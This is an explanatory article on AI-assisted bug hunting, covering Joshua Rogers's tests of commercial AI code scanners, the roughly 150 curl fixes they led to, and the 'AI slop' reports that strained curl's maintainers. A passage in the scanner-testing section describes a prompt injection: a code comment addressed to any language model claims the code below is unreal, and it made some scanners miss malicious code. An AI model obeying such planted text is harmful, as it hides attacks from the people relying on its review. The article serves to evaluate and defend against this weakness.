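# Joshua Rogers on AI-assisted bug hunting and the curl vulnerability reports

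## Who is Joshua Rogers, and why did curl distrust AI bug reports?

Joshua Rogers is an Australian security researcher who, in September 2025, sent the developers of curl a list of more than two hundred suspected defects. curl is a free tool for transferring data over networks, and many other programs and devices depend on it. Rogers found the suspected defects with commercial products that use a large language model to read source code, and he also published a review of those products. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was by then well known for complaining about worthless bug reports written with AI. He and his colleagues nevertheless fixed about fifty of the defects on that first list, and Stenberg publicly praised Rogers's work.

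This was unexpected because curl's developers already checked their code more thoroughly than most projects do, and over nearly two years they had learned to distrust security reports that looked AI-generated.

### curl and its security reports

A bug is any defect in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, such as crashing a machine or taking it over. The curl developers fix several hundred ordinary bugs in a normal release, but vulnerabilities are rare. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, Stenberg (2022) counted 111 in the program's first 24 years.

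Stenberg writes in *A new breed of analyzers*, his account of the Rogers episode, that curl has almost 180,000 lines of C and grew out of a project that began in late 1996. It handles 28 kinds of address, from ordinary web links to protocols that hardly anyone uses now, and it has run on more than 100 operating systems. The security firm AISLE counts more than 20 billion devices with curl installed. C programmers have to manage memory by hand, and many serious vulnerabilities come from mistakes in doing so. A classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the space it set aside for some data.

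Developers look for such mistakes automatically in two main ways. Static analysis, or SAST (static application security testing), examines source code without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of malformed inputs until something fails. The curl developers do both continuously. They compile with the strictest warnings, run the static analysers scan-build, clang-tidy, CodeSonar, Coverity and CodeQL, and use OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Stenberg says they deal with everything these tools flag.

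An outside security company, Trail of Bits, also audited the part of curl that handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. It found no major problems, as Stenberg reported in *curl HTTP/3 security audit* (2024), but it did find that the project had accidentally reduced how much of the code its fuzzing reached. The static analysers can't cover every version of curl either, because they need a working build and developers can combine curl's optional parts in too many ways for anyone to analyse them all.

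Someone outside the curl project who thinks they have found a vulnerability reports it privately through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organisations. A team of seven maintainers, who look after the project and decide which changes go in, then triages the report by deciding whether it is correct, whether it concerns a vulnerability, and how serious it is. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the routine. Someone usually answers within the hour. The team then spends anything from hours to several days on the claim, and most reports turn out to be false positives, which describe no real problem. Plain bugs go to the public bug tracker. If the flaw is a real vulnerability, the team rates it low, medium, high or critical, writes a fix, and gives it a public identifier called a CVE. In about five years the team confirmed some eighty vulnerabilities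 and rated only two of them above medium.

From 2019 curl also had a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for valid reports. Rewards were roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024). By July 2025 the bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had long considered it a success.

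### Rogers's career

Rogers comes from Melbourne and settled in Poland, where he worked on the security team of the browser company Opera Software. *AI slop?*, an interview in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, credits him with fifteen years in security; his website's *About Me* page, which he describes as outdated, lists "12+". Among security people he was already known for SSH-Snake, an open-source script that searches a computer for SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) and uses them to move from one machine to the next.

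Rogers took a full-time security job at a cryptocurrency firm in January 2025, according to *Retrospective*, the follow-up to his scanner review. His interest in the scanners began with that job. He told the podcast host Josh Bressers that his employer reviewed its own code and wanted a tool to take over some of the work.

He later went to work for AISLE, one of the companies in the field. *Retrospective* lists its product among those he had not yet tried. By 21 May 2026 AISLE was publishing articles under his name, and it credits him with reporting the vulnerabilities it found in curl that year. The Toronto AI company Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE in November 2026, according to Nichols (2026) in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, and AISLE now trades as Cohere Cyber.

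### The Squid audit

Rogers had once before sent a very long list of flaws to a volunteer project, Squid, and had found them without AI. Squid is a caching proxy, a program that sits between users and the web, passes on their requests and keeps copies of what comes back. Companies use it to filter or speed up their staff's browsing. Rogers wrote in *55 Vulnerabilities in Squid Caching Proxy and 35 0days* that more than 2.5 million Squid installations were reachable over the internet.

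According to his *Squid Security Audit*, Rogers began auditing the Squid proxy in February 2021. He used fuzzing, static analysis and manual code review to examine nearly every component in every configuration he could think of. He also added leak detection to AFL++, a popular fuzzer. He found 55 vulnerabilities and 26 other bugs that didn't directly affect security. Many of the vulnerabilities let an attacker crash the proxy with a malformed message. Some were more serious, including a buffer overflow in the code that checks passwords and a flaw that let an attacker poison the stored copies of web pages.

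Rogers reported all the flaws at once. Squid's developers thanked him but, as he recalled to Bressers, said they could not fix any of them because they had no time, no money and too few people. He offered to write patches and work through the list with them. He saw no reason to hurry, since the flaws had been there for years.

On the podcast Rogers said that it "took two and a half years to get through all of these issues". But when he went public after waiting that long, on 11 October 2023, he wrote that 35 of the 55 vulnerabilities were still present (Rogers, 2023, *Squid Caching Proxy Security Audit*, posted to a mailing list for open-source security). Most had no CVE, and there was no patch or workaround for them.

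The project published a full reply a year later, in October 2024, more than three and a half years after Rogers started. In *Squid Project Status with regard to "Joshua 55" vulnerabilities*, Chemolli (2024) thanked Rogers, said that the publication had caught the developers off guard, and reported that they had by then fixed the vast majority of the high-impact flaws. Several were still open, most of them in two optional features. The developers had already deleted the code for one of these features and expected to delete the other.

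Squid received accurate bug reports but had far too few people to deal with them all. Rogers himself concluded in his write-up: "Hammering them with demands to fix the issues won't get far." curl had a full-time lead developer and an experienced security team, so it was better placed to handle a long list of real bugs, but the team was spending a growing share of its time on reports that were wrong.

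### AI slop

Most security reports to curl had always been wrong. Of the 129 the project received in the two years to March 2022, 17 (13%) described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that by January 2024 the bounty had drawn 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The rest described neither, but Stenberg did not much mind them. People hoping for easy money would search the code for suspicious patterns and send in whatever they found, and he could reject these reports about as fast as spam.

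Language models made bad bug reports look credible. Reports that were wrong or invented, but plausible enough to waste a maintainer's time, became known as AI slop. One of Stenberg's first examples arrived on 28 December 2023 and claimed a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. It was written in proper English and included a proposed fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Nineteen minutes after his first reply, Stenberg had read the code three times and still could not find the overflow, so he asked where it was. The answers contained more made-up details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He could not be certain that a language model had written the replies, though they showed several signs of it.

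A later specimen shows how much detail an invented report can carry. On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user, evilginx (2025), in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, told the curl team that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory. HTTP/3 splits a connection into parallel streams. The alleged attack was to declare that stream 3 depends on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and so send curl round in a circle. The report has everything a busy reader would look for:

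- a patch that adds the attack to an existing piece of server software, and code for the malicious server itself;
- a session in a debugger, a program for stopping another program mid-run and inspecting its memory, which shows curl crashing in a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`;
- a processor register holding `0x4141414141414141`, the letter A eight times over, which is what an expert expects to see when an attacker's filler text has overwritten memory;
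- a rule for detecting the attack on a network, and a risk rating of "High".

There is no such function in curl, as heise's *cURL maintainer* reported that week. A debugger cannot stop inside a function that does not exist, so the crash, the register and the overwritten memory must be made up as well. The patch has smaller giveaways. Its fingerprints of the file before and after the change should look like random characters, but they are `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, and the line for the author's name is blank. The security researcher Harry Sintonen, in *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, pointed out that the report looks convincing at a glance to anyone who is not an expert, and that it is too vague about the actual steps to be reproduced. He also thought that some other projects were paying for reports like it.

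This one exhausted Stenberg's patience. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, he announced that anyone reporting a flaw to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that he would immediately ban anyone who submitted slop. He compared the flood of reports to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with junk traffic. He added that the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

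Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, told his mailing list that by 9 May curl had received 32 security reports in 2025. Six were AI slop, ten were ordinary bugs and two were genuine vulnerabilities, the later of which arrived on 23 January. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, reported similar proportions for early July, with about 20% slop and about 5% genuine vulnerabilities.

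So the share of genuine reports had fallen to around a third of its earlier level. The AI slop that Stenberg could identify does not explain the whole fall, because excluding it raises the genuine share for 2025 only from 5% to about 6%. He thought there was more AI slop than he could prove, and he also complained of "human slop", equally bad reports with no visible sign of AI use.

Bogus reports wore the team down because they took far more effort to reject than to produce. Asking a chatbot for a vulnerability takes a minute and costs next to nothing. To reject the answer, a maintainer has to establish that the flaw doesn't exist, which means reading the code in question and often arguing with the sender. The team also can't skip reports that seem AI-written, because plenty of honest researchers use a language model to tidy up their English, and the one report in twenty that describes a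 real vulnerability might be one of theirs. Security takes precedence over all other work at curl, so a bogus report also delays work on real bugs.

Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or between one and a half and twelve hours of work in total. Eight such reports had come in during the week before he wrote. He works on curl full-time and could cope, but some of his colleagues have perhaps three hours a week for the project, and one bad report could use up all of that time.

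People who sent bad reports risked very little. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation after a rejected report, but anyone can open a new account. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each submission, refundable if the report was sound, but thought this was too hostile for an open project. He also considered ending payments for reports, at the risk of losing some skilled researchers, and did so in February 2026.

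Even so, Stenberg never claimed that AI could not find bugs. In January 2024 he had written that working tools were sure to appear, and that even a little intelligent human checking would greatly improve their output. He first saw evidence for this on 11 August 2025, when Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to hunt for vulnerabilities, reported a real flaw in curl. As far as he could tell, it was the first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report the project had received.

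Rogers was working through his own scan results around this time, but he hesitated to send curl anything. Stenberg kept a public list of slop reports, which had 21 entries by July. Rogers told Elektroniktidningen that he could "literally see the bugs in the code" but still worried about the "0.001% chance" that he was wrong and would end up in this hall of shame.

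## How do the AI scanners work, and what did Rogers's tests find?

The results that Rogers hesitated to send to curl came from AI scanners, which he calls AI SASTs. He had trouble finding these tools. His Google searches returned blog posts, academic papers, hobby projects and ten-year-old products with "AI" newly added to the title. He told Bressers that he found some through Reddit and that a friend found others in a database of startups. Rogers named six in his September 2025 review, *Hacking with AI SASTs*: Almanax, Amplify, Corgea, DryRun, Gecko and ZeroPath. He tested all of them except DryRun.

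### The three stages of a scan

The companies keep most of their methods secret, so Rogers worked out what he could from the scanners' output and an article by ZeroPath. He warned that some of his account might be wrong. He divides a scan into intake, discovery and validation.

During intake, the scanner turns the source code into a syntax tree, a structured outline that labels every function, assignment and call. Rogers guesses that it also stores the code in an index so the language model can fetch relevant passages later. ZeroPath (2024) describes a further step, in which its software maps which functions call which others and marks those that outsiders can reach.

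Some scanners also try to work out what the program is for, which helps them avoid silly mistakes. When Rogers scanned the Squid proxy, one finding was that an outsider could use Squid to reach an external address, which is what a proxy is meant to allow.

Scanners may also leave files out at this point. Almanax silently dropped every directory named `tests`, and Corgea told Rogers that its system ignored files that seemed deliberately vulnerable. He objected that an attacker could then hide malicious code by making it look like a test.

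To discover vulnerabilities, the scanner needs starting points, because it isn't useful to give a model several hundred thousand lines of code and ask it to find them. Conventional static analysis can supply these starting points. A typical rule looks for a path from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it. According to GitHub's *The architecture of SAST tools* (2024), most tools trace only parts of these paths, while GitHub's own CodeQL builds a database of the whole program to follow them in full.

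Rogers reports that some AI scanners run CodeQL, or the open-source search tool opengrep, with rules so permissive that many of the alarms are wrong, and leave the model to sort through them. Such loose rules are impractical for people who use these tools directly, because somebody has to read every alarm. A scanner can also have the model check every function or every file in turn, and ZeroPath's detailed output suggested to Rogers that it did this. Once the model has a suspicious spot, it looks up the functions involved, follows the variables and searches for similar code.

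Rogers could check part of this reconstruction against metis, a free scanner from the chip designer Arm, because its code is public. He read how it works but did not run it. The scanner splits a codebase into chunks and stores them, retrieves the context for each file, and sends a model prompts written for the programming language. It then reports the model's answers, apparently without validating them.

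In the commercial products, validation removes reported bugs that other code already guards against, bugs in code that never runs, duplicates, and bugs the model hallucinated. ZeroPath says it has a model estimate the chance that each proposed attack would work, and drops attacks that fall below a threshold. The remaining findings get a severity rating.

Rogers found this stage inconsistent. ZeroPath often reported the same problem twice, and it misread macros in C and C++ (abbreviations that the compiler expands first). A year earlier, the company had not listed either language as supported. Severity ratings were so erratic that he ignored them. Scanners rated some flaws he considered critical as low, and could rate a one-byte read past the end of a buffer as critical. Even a very large program produced no more than about 250 findings, so he could review them all himself.

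In his follow-up article, Rogers compares traditional analysers to spell-checkers, which look for mistakes on a fixed list, and AI scanners to grammar checkers, which use context. According to a comment in one of his examples, the code checked that a number was a positive integer, but it rejected only negative numbers and so let zero through. Testing whether a number is below zero is normal, so a list of dangerous patterns would not include it. The mistake shows only when someone compares the comment with the code.

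The comparison is slightly oversimplified, though. Rogers writes that the products "aren't based on static rule-sets and queries", but ZeroPath's own description includes "a large set of static rules". Rules still help determine which code a scanner examines, and the model then assesses that code.

### The tests and their results

Rogers first tested the scanners on code samples containing known flaws from 14 classes in CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The classes included SQL injection, where a program runs a user's input as part of a database command, and path traversal, where a file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. He also tested them on a collection of malicious JavaScript packages. Finally, he scanned larger programs, and by the time of the review he had findings from about 20 well-known open-source codebases.

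| Product | Planted flaws found | Malicious code found | Larger programs | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | practically 100% | some; not tested deliberately | hundreds of real bugs | few or many, depending on the program |
| Corgea | 80% | about 30% | major flaws, some spanning several files | about 50% |
| Almanax | 85% | about 15% | very few bugs | apparently few on common JavaScript flaws |
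| Gecko | almost none | none | almost none | not stated |
| Amplify | almost none | none | almost none | nearly all findings |

Rogers ranked Corgea above Almanax even though Corgea scored lower on the planted flaws. Almanax did poorly when a vulnerability involved more than one file, as many do in large programs, and it missed an SQL injection in a sample of about ten lines. Corgea also missed an obvious SQL injection, in a proposed code change, that ZeroPath caught.

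Rogers's verdict on malicious code is hard to reconcile with his figures. He recommends Almanax for finding it, told Bressers that Almanax had worked really well on JavaScript packages, and wrote in his slides that malicious-code detection "didn't work at all" in the other products. Yet by his own figures Almanax caught about 15% and Corgea about twice as much, which is too little for either to be a dependable defence. He may have been thinking of simple cases, which the slides call Almanax's strength, but he does not explain the discrepancy.

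Rogers also tried to hide malicious code from the scanners using a trick known as prompt injection. He added a comment, addressed to any language model, in which he claimed that everything below it was unreal and needed no analysis. Almanax missed the code, and Corgea caught it only sometimes. They did no better when he used hidden characters to conceal malicious activity.

Gecko Security advertises more than 30 previously unknown vulnerabilities found with its product, but Rogers found almost nothing with it. Both can be true, since the company could choose its targets and take its time.

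Rogers had skipped DryRun because the trial required a contract. Its founder gave him access after the review appeared, and Rogers ranked it second or third. At the time, DryRun scanned only proposed changes, so he could not run it on all of curl, and he gave no figures. He also tried Ghost Security, a scanner for web applications, which produced only false positives on a project built with React, a popular toolkit for web pages. As far as he could tell, the company withdrew its React support when he pointed this out.

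These percentages are rough. Rogers did not publish how many samples he used. If there were 20, the gap between Almanax's 85% and Corgea's 80% would be one sample. He and a colleague were evaluating the products for their employer on free trials, and he did not systematically count what the scanners found in larger programs. Planted flaws are also easier to recognise than most real ones. The wide gap between ZeroPath and the bottom two products is much more believable than the order of those in between.

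Nobody paid Rogers for the review, and the companies did not know he was writing one. But in the same disclosure, he offered to find bugs in open-source software and advertise the product he had used if any of the companies would pay him in money or shares. That gave him some reason to review them favorably, although he did criticize ZeroPath's slow interface and long-winded descriptions. The best check on his enthusiasm comes from maintainers who had to act on the results. Stenberg said around 20% of ZeroPath's curl findings were false positives.

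### Bugs in sudo and other programs

ZeroPath found bugs in several other widely used programs, including the web framework Next.js and the video library libwebm. It reported more than 200 real bugs in Squid, which Rogers had already audited without AI. The clearest record outside curl is for sudo, which lets permitted users of Linux and similar systems run commands as root, the account with full control of the system.

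Some of the sudo bugs were almost comical. In one place the code calculated a new size for a buffer and then created the buffer with the old size. In another it freed memory incorrectly, but the faulty line could never run because audit logging was completely broken. Rogers told Bressers that the critical bugs were in a feature he had never heard of, which sends a record of sudo's use to a separate log server. When sudo checked the certificate that proves a server's identity, it accepted one issued for a different name if that name pointed to the same network address.

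Rogers kept scanning sudo after the review. ZeroPath later listed 36 resulting fixes, dated from 16 October to 26 December 2025, about half of them in the log server. One stopped sudo from recording users' passwords in readable form by default. Another changed what sudo did when an administrator had asked for an encrypted connection to a directory of users but the installed software could not provide one. Previously, sudo printed a warning and connected without encryption. ZeroPath wrote the security assessments in this list itself, and two of the bugs were in code that sudo's developers had not yet released.

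One of the 36, a bug in sudo, has independent confirmation. sudo can email the administrator when something goes wrong, and it is supposed to give up root privileges before starting the mail program. If that step failed, sudo continued as root. sudo's maintainer fixed the bug on 8 November 2025.

Four months later, the security company Qualys used the same mistake in an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of an Ubuntu machine. According to Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026), the attack also needed the Postfix mail server and a newly discovered flaw in AppArmor, a Linux security component. The Qualys researchers were writing to sudo's maintainer when they noticed that ZeroPath had already found the sudo flaw. Ubuntu published a security notice for it on 12 March 2026.

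Qualys adds that nobody could have exploited the sudo flaw without the one in AppArmor. This supports what Rogers had told Bressers the previous October, that he reported bugs even when he could see no way to trigger them, since a later change might turn them into vulnerabilities.

### Rogers's routine

Rogers runs a full scan, runs it again, adds a rule in plain language and then scans once more. He repeats the scan because a language model's answers vary from run to run, so a second scan can find bugs that the first missed.

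Repeating a scan can raise the chance of finding a bug. Suppose each scan has a 40% chance of finding a particular bug, and so a 60% chance of missing it. If the scans are independent, the chance that three scans all miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 78%.

Real scans are not fully independent, because they use the same model and tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose a scanner finds half of a program's bugs 80% of the time and never finds the other half. One scan still finds 40% of the bugs on average, but three find only about 50%, and further repeats will never find the rest. Repeats also added some reading time, since ZeroPath did not merge duplicates from different runs. The scans themselves were cheap. Rogers recalled a price of around $200 a month for 25 codebases.

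Rogers's most productive rule covered ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. In it, he told the scanner to work out what the programmer had meant to do and added, "If the intent disagrees with the actual code written, report this as a bug." ZeroPath appeared to apply the rule to every function, and many of its critical findings came from the rule. Corgea had a button to "optimize" such rules, which turned his few sentences into a long checklist. Under the checklist, a mismatch counted only if it could lead to a vulnerability or critical malfunction, which would have excluded many of the small inconsistencies Rogers valued most. He did not measure which version worked better.

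When Rogers could not understand a finding, he gave ChatGPT the description and the relevant code and asked whether the bug was real. He also let it request searches of the codebase, which he ran. ZeroPath's wordy descriptions were tiresome to read but useful for this. For some bugs, he had ChatGPT write a short program to trigger the fault. A program that does so is much better evidence than a second opinion, because two language models can easily make the same mistake.

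Rogers wanted a person to make the decisions. The scanners could propose fixes, and he often read these to understand a finding, but he told Bressers that he did not think he had ever passed one on unchanged. The fixes tended to treat the immediate symptom and ignore how the rest of the program worked. He advised security teams to let a scanner block changes with high-severity findings, but not apply its own fixes.

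### The bug every scanner missed

Rogers illustrated what the scanners overlook with a bug he had found by hand in image-size, a JavaScript package that reads the dimensions of pictures and had 14.5 million downloads a week. Some image formats store their contents in a row of boxes, each beginning with its own length. The package tracks its position in the file and adds each box's length to reach the next box. If a box's stated length is zero, the position never advances. The package then reads the same box forever, and a website that uses it to measure visitors' pictures can hang.

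None of the scanners found this. Rogers then wrote a rule about infinite loops, with examples, and they still missed it. His examples may not have helped much because they showed loops that never change the variable they test, whereas image-size does add a length to its offset, but that length is zero. The length also comes from a different function, so a scanner has to look at both pieces of code together.

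Rogers had reported the bug in April 2025 and supplied a fix, but the package still had the bug when he published the review. Another user then found the same mistake in the code for a different image format, as Rogers describes in *Two infinite loop / DoS vulnerabilities in image-size*. DevGuard's *GHSA-5p2g-fcmc-qvqq* (2026) lists only versions before 2.0.3 as affected, so a later release appears to have fixed the original bug.

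Rogers told Bressers about another scan, which found no vulnerabilities in an acquaintance's program written in 1990s-style C. He and a friend could see some after a hard look. Two examples cannot establish how often scanners miss bugs, and Rogers says this is difficult to measure because most old bugs already have a public CVE, which a scanner may look up. A fair test therefore needs real flaws that nobody has published. His slides nevertheless credit the products with a "low false negative rate", meaning they miss little. His tests support that claim for ZeroPath on planted flaws, but not for unknown bugs in real programs.

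### The scanners since 2025

These results describe the products as they were in 2025, and the market has changed since then. By May 2026 ZeroPath was competing with general coding agents, AI programs that read and edit code for developers. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Not a SAST Program* (2026), ZeroPath reports that people constantly ask whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex could replace a scanner. The company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, concedes that the agents are good at reading code but argues that they do not cover a whole codebase or keep track of findings over time.

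A test by Eddie Zhang offers some independent support for the point about coverage. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reported in July that Zhang had tried several AI-assisted methods on a vulnerability in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. The vulnerability was unpublished, so the models could not look it up. The strongest general models found it only some of the time, and an autonomous hacking agent failed to find it in almost 12 hours. A smaller model running on local hardware found it every time, because Zhang's software made it go through the code file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. The test covered only one vulnerability, but it suggests that repeated scans help partly because each run happens to look at different parts of the code, and that a scanner that reads everything would need fewer runs.

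## What did Rogers report to curl, and why did Stenberg welcome it?

Rogers's first report reached the curl team on 16 September 2025 and concerned a feature that nobody was using. The feature let curl transfer files over FTP, an old protocol, with servers that check users' identity through Kerberos, a login system common in large organisations. Stenberg (2025) confirmed in *Bye bye Kerberos FTP* that this code had a flaw that might have let a malicious server overflow one of curl's buffers. Vulners' *curl* reproduces the start of an unsigned HackerOne report on the same code, probably by Rogers. Its author states that AI created the demonstration of the bug but not the report, and explains that a number can grow too large and wrap round, defeating the check that follows.

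Stenberg had made the mistake himself in May 2024. The same change broke Kerberos FTP completely, so an attacker could never reach the overflow. curl's tests did not cover the feature, and no user had complained in more than a year of releases. Stenberg concluded that nobody needed it and deleted the code, ending support that dated from July 2007. The overflow got no CVE because it had put nobody at risk. Rogers considered the deletion a big win, because a finding like this gives a security team a reason to remove old code.

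### From finished patches to raw lists

At first Rogers checked the findings himself and sent curl fixes as pull requests (proposed code changes). ZeroPath (2025) counts 20 of these pull requests. Rogers told Bressers that after he had reported about 15 bugs, Stenberg emailed to ask where they were coming from. The bugs were unrelated, and some were in code that Stenberg had not touched for years, so they did not look like the work of someone reading through the program. Rogers explained that he was testing AI scanners. Stenberg then asked for all the results, unchecked, and said he would triage them himself.

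The first list contained more than 200 suspected defects. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing worked through it in a couple of days and thought they were finished. But Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 3, 2025*, told his mailing list that Rogers planned to run his tools again now that curl had merged so many fixes. By 10 October Rogers had sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 items. He estimated that ZeroPath had found about 98% of the bugs that curl fixed.

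Other people were using AI on curl at the same time. The Big Sleep team's August report had already led to CVE-2025-9086, although Stenberg could not tell how much of that work the AI had done. On 23 September, while Stenberg and Eissing were working through Rogers's first list, Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported another real vulnerability, found with his company's AI tools. Fort also sent two lists with about twenty suspected defects in total. Someone else offered Stenberg between 10 and 100 findings after his praise for Rogers was picked up by Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, at the start of October.

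### How many bugs did curl fix?

Published counts of the fixes range from 22 to 170, mainly because people counted at different times. The lowest comes from Stenberg's September Mastodon post about Rogers. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison copied the post and searched curl's repository for completed changes credited to Rogers's data. He found 49, which matches Stenberg's figure for the first list.

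| Date in 2025 | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 22 fixes | first list, with over twice as many items still to check | Willison |
| 10 October | about 50 fixes | the whole first list | Stenberg |
| 10 October | over 400 suspected defects | Rogers's three lists and Fort's two | Stenberg |
| 17 October | 809 suspected defects, about 15% confirmed and fixed | everything from ZeroPath and AISLE | Stenberg |
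| October | about 150 fixes | bugs that ZeroPath found | Rogers |
| 21 October | nearly 170 fixes | bugs that ZeroPath found | ZeroPath |

The October totals don't fully agree. Fifteen percent of 809 is about 120. The breakdown in ZeroPath's article, 20 pull requests from Rogers and around 130 later patches, adds up to about 150, not 170. Stenberg may have left out the fixes Rogers submitted himself, since they were not on the lists. Adding them would bring Stenberg's total to about 140. One patch can also fix more than one reported problem. Rogers's scans therefore most likely led to around 150 fixes in five weeks.

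A smaller share of the later findings led to fixes. If the first 200 or so led to 50 fixes, the remaining 600 led to only about 70, or 12%. Stenberg wrote on 17 October that the developers had mostly done the easy fixes and that returns were diminishing. Some of the later items may also have been duplicates from repeated scans.

Many findings on the first list were neither wrong nor worth acting on. Stenberg put ZeroPath's false positives at about 20%, but curl merged fixes for only 25% of the list. If the 20% applies to a list of 200, about 40 findings were false and 50 led to fixes. That leaves about 110 that the developers thought too minor to bother with or did not quite agree with. Maintainers can therefore have a lot to read even when the false positive rate is low.

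### Three of the bugs

One bug was in curl's code for SASL, a framework that lets a program and a server agree on a way to log in. curl records the available login methods as a row of bits, with a 1 for each method it may try. A comment in the code says that the next line removes an "offending" method from this row. But that line uses exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. It switches a bit off if it was on, and on if it was off. With four methods, the results look like this:

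| | Method is available | Method is already off |
|---|---|---|
| Available methods | 0110 | 0100 |
| Method to remove | 0010 | 0010 |
| Result of exclusive-or | 0100 (removed) | 0110 (added) |
| Intended result | 0100 | 0100 |

The usual way to remove a method safely is to invert the second row, which gives 1101, and keep only the bits that are 1 in both rows. ZeroPath's statement that the faulty line "does the opposite of removing" the method is true only when the method is already off. According to Rogers, the mistake kept curl from disabling some methods that a server offered but curl did not support.

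Another bug could leave email unencrypted. A program that sends mail over SMTP, the standard mail protocol, often starts with an unencrypted connection. The server lists its features, and if the list includes the word STARTTLS, the program can switch to encryption before it sends a password or a message. The SMTP standard allows the word to be in capital or small letters, but curl recognised only capitals, so it treated a server that listed `starttls` as not offering encryption. Users who had set curl to encrypt only where possible could then send everything unencrypted without knowing it, while those who had set it to require encryption would get an error. curl's code for IMAP, a protocol for reading mail, contained the same mistake.

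The third bug concerned TFTP, a simple protocol for moving files, mostly within local networks. The server picks a port (a numbered channel on its machine) for each transfer and sends the file in numbered blocks. The standard requires the client to discard packets from anywhere other than that port. curl accepted packets from any sender and updated its record of the server's address each time one arrived. If an attacker on the same network sent a packet with the next block number, curl would save the attacker's data as part of the file, send its acknowledgement to the attacker's machine, and continue the transfer with that machine instead of the real server.

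### Why had older tools missed them?

Stenberg thinks one of the main reasons is that the AI scanner needs no build, so it also covered the many parts of curl that the older analysers had rarely checked. Rogers told Bressers that most of the findings were in old code, such as the Kerberos feature.

Another part of the Kerberos code had contained a memory leak for over a decade. curl receives a message from the server and checks that it is four bytes long. If it isn't, curl gives up without freeing the memory that holds the message. A malicious server could trigger this repeatedly until the program ran out of memory. curl's developers test for leaks, but a test reveals a leak only if it runs the code that leaks, which here requires a server that sends a message of the wrong length.

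A conventional analyser might well have found this leak in a build that included Kerberos. ZeroPath therefore overstates its case when it claims that traditional scanners would never have detected any of the bugs it describes, which include dozens of memory leaks. The claim is more convincing for the SMTP and TFTP bugs. Nothing in that code looks wrong unless the reader knows the protocol, and as Rogers points out, no human reviewer will read the standard for every component of curl.

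ZeroPath suggests that its product reads these standards. But Rogers saw no sign that any of the scanners had access to the internet or online documentation, so the standards were probably in the language model's training data. Rogers was surprised, and wrote that the scanner was "somehow equipped with this knowledge".

Comments in the code were also useful evidence, though not always reliable. In one case, a comment described part of a function's input as optional, but leaving it out would have crashed the program. The scanner reported this as a bug in the code, and the developers fixed it by correcting the comment. Stenberg warned that outdated comments can also lead the scanner to report problems that do not exist.

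### Were any of the bugs vulnerabilities?

Stenberg wrote in September that the first list might contain "one or two actual security flaws". Nothing on it seems to have qualified apart from the unreachable Kerberos overflow. curl's records of the vulnerabilities in version 8.8.0, released in May 2024, contain nothing credited to Rogers before 24 June 2026, by which time he was working for AISLE. These records omit flaws introduced after that version, but most of Rogers's findings were in older code.

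The TFTP bug is a less obvious candidate than it may seem, because TFTP has no encryption. An attacker who controls part of the route between the two machines could alter the file even if curl checked the sender. The bug made such tampering easier and made it possible for attackers who could only send packets to the victim.

Fort sent far fewer findings than Rogers in 2025, but by early January 2026 he had received credit for four CVEs. The first, which curl published on 5 November 2025, is probably the vulnerability he reported on 23 September. When curl used the wolfSSH software library to transfer files over SFTP, a secure protocol, it did not verify that it had reached the right server. curl's announcement of version 8.17.0 lists the removal of support for wolfSSH and Kerberos FTP. curl published the other three CVEs on 7 January 2026. It rated two of the four low and two medium, and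 paid $6,090 for them in total. Rogers may have sent more findings partly because he had told his scanner to report ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

### How did the reports differ from slop?

curl kept receiving AI slop during this time, and added two more such reports to its public collection in the week before 25 October. Stenberg said that "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI".

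The most important difference was that Rogers's lists contained many real defects. They were also much quicker to check. If "a couple of days" means two eight-hour days each for Stenberg and Eissing, they spent about ten minutes on each item. A single bogus vulnerability report took the team between one and a half and twelve hours. When someone claims that attackers can take over a user's machine, several people have to make sure it isn't true. A report of a mixed-up variable in a named line of code is a much smaller claim, and one developer who knows the code can confirm or dismiss it.

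Rogers's own checking mattered mainly at the start, when about 15 accurate reports showed Stenberg that the source was worth his time. Rogers then sent him a raw list at his request, and most of the fixes came from results Rogers had not reviewed. Bressers suggested in the interview that Rogers could not have sent such a list because the false positives would have put him on the list of shame, but Stenberg knew what he was getting and had agreed to do the triage. Rogers guessed that copying and pasting scanner results to maintainers would have worked perhaps half the time.

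After sending the lists, Rogers stayed in contact with the developers and, like Fort, kept working with them once they had dealt with the first wave. Because some of the items might have been exploitable, the curl project showed the lists only to its security team and the people who had reported them.

### Stenberg's praise and reservations

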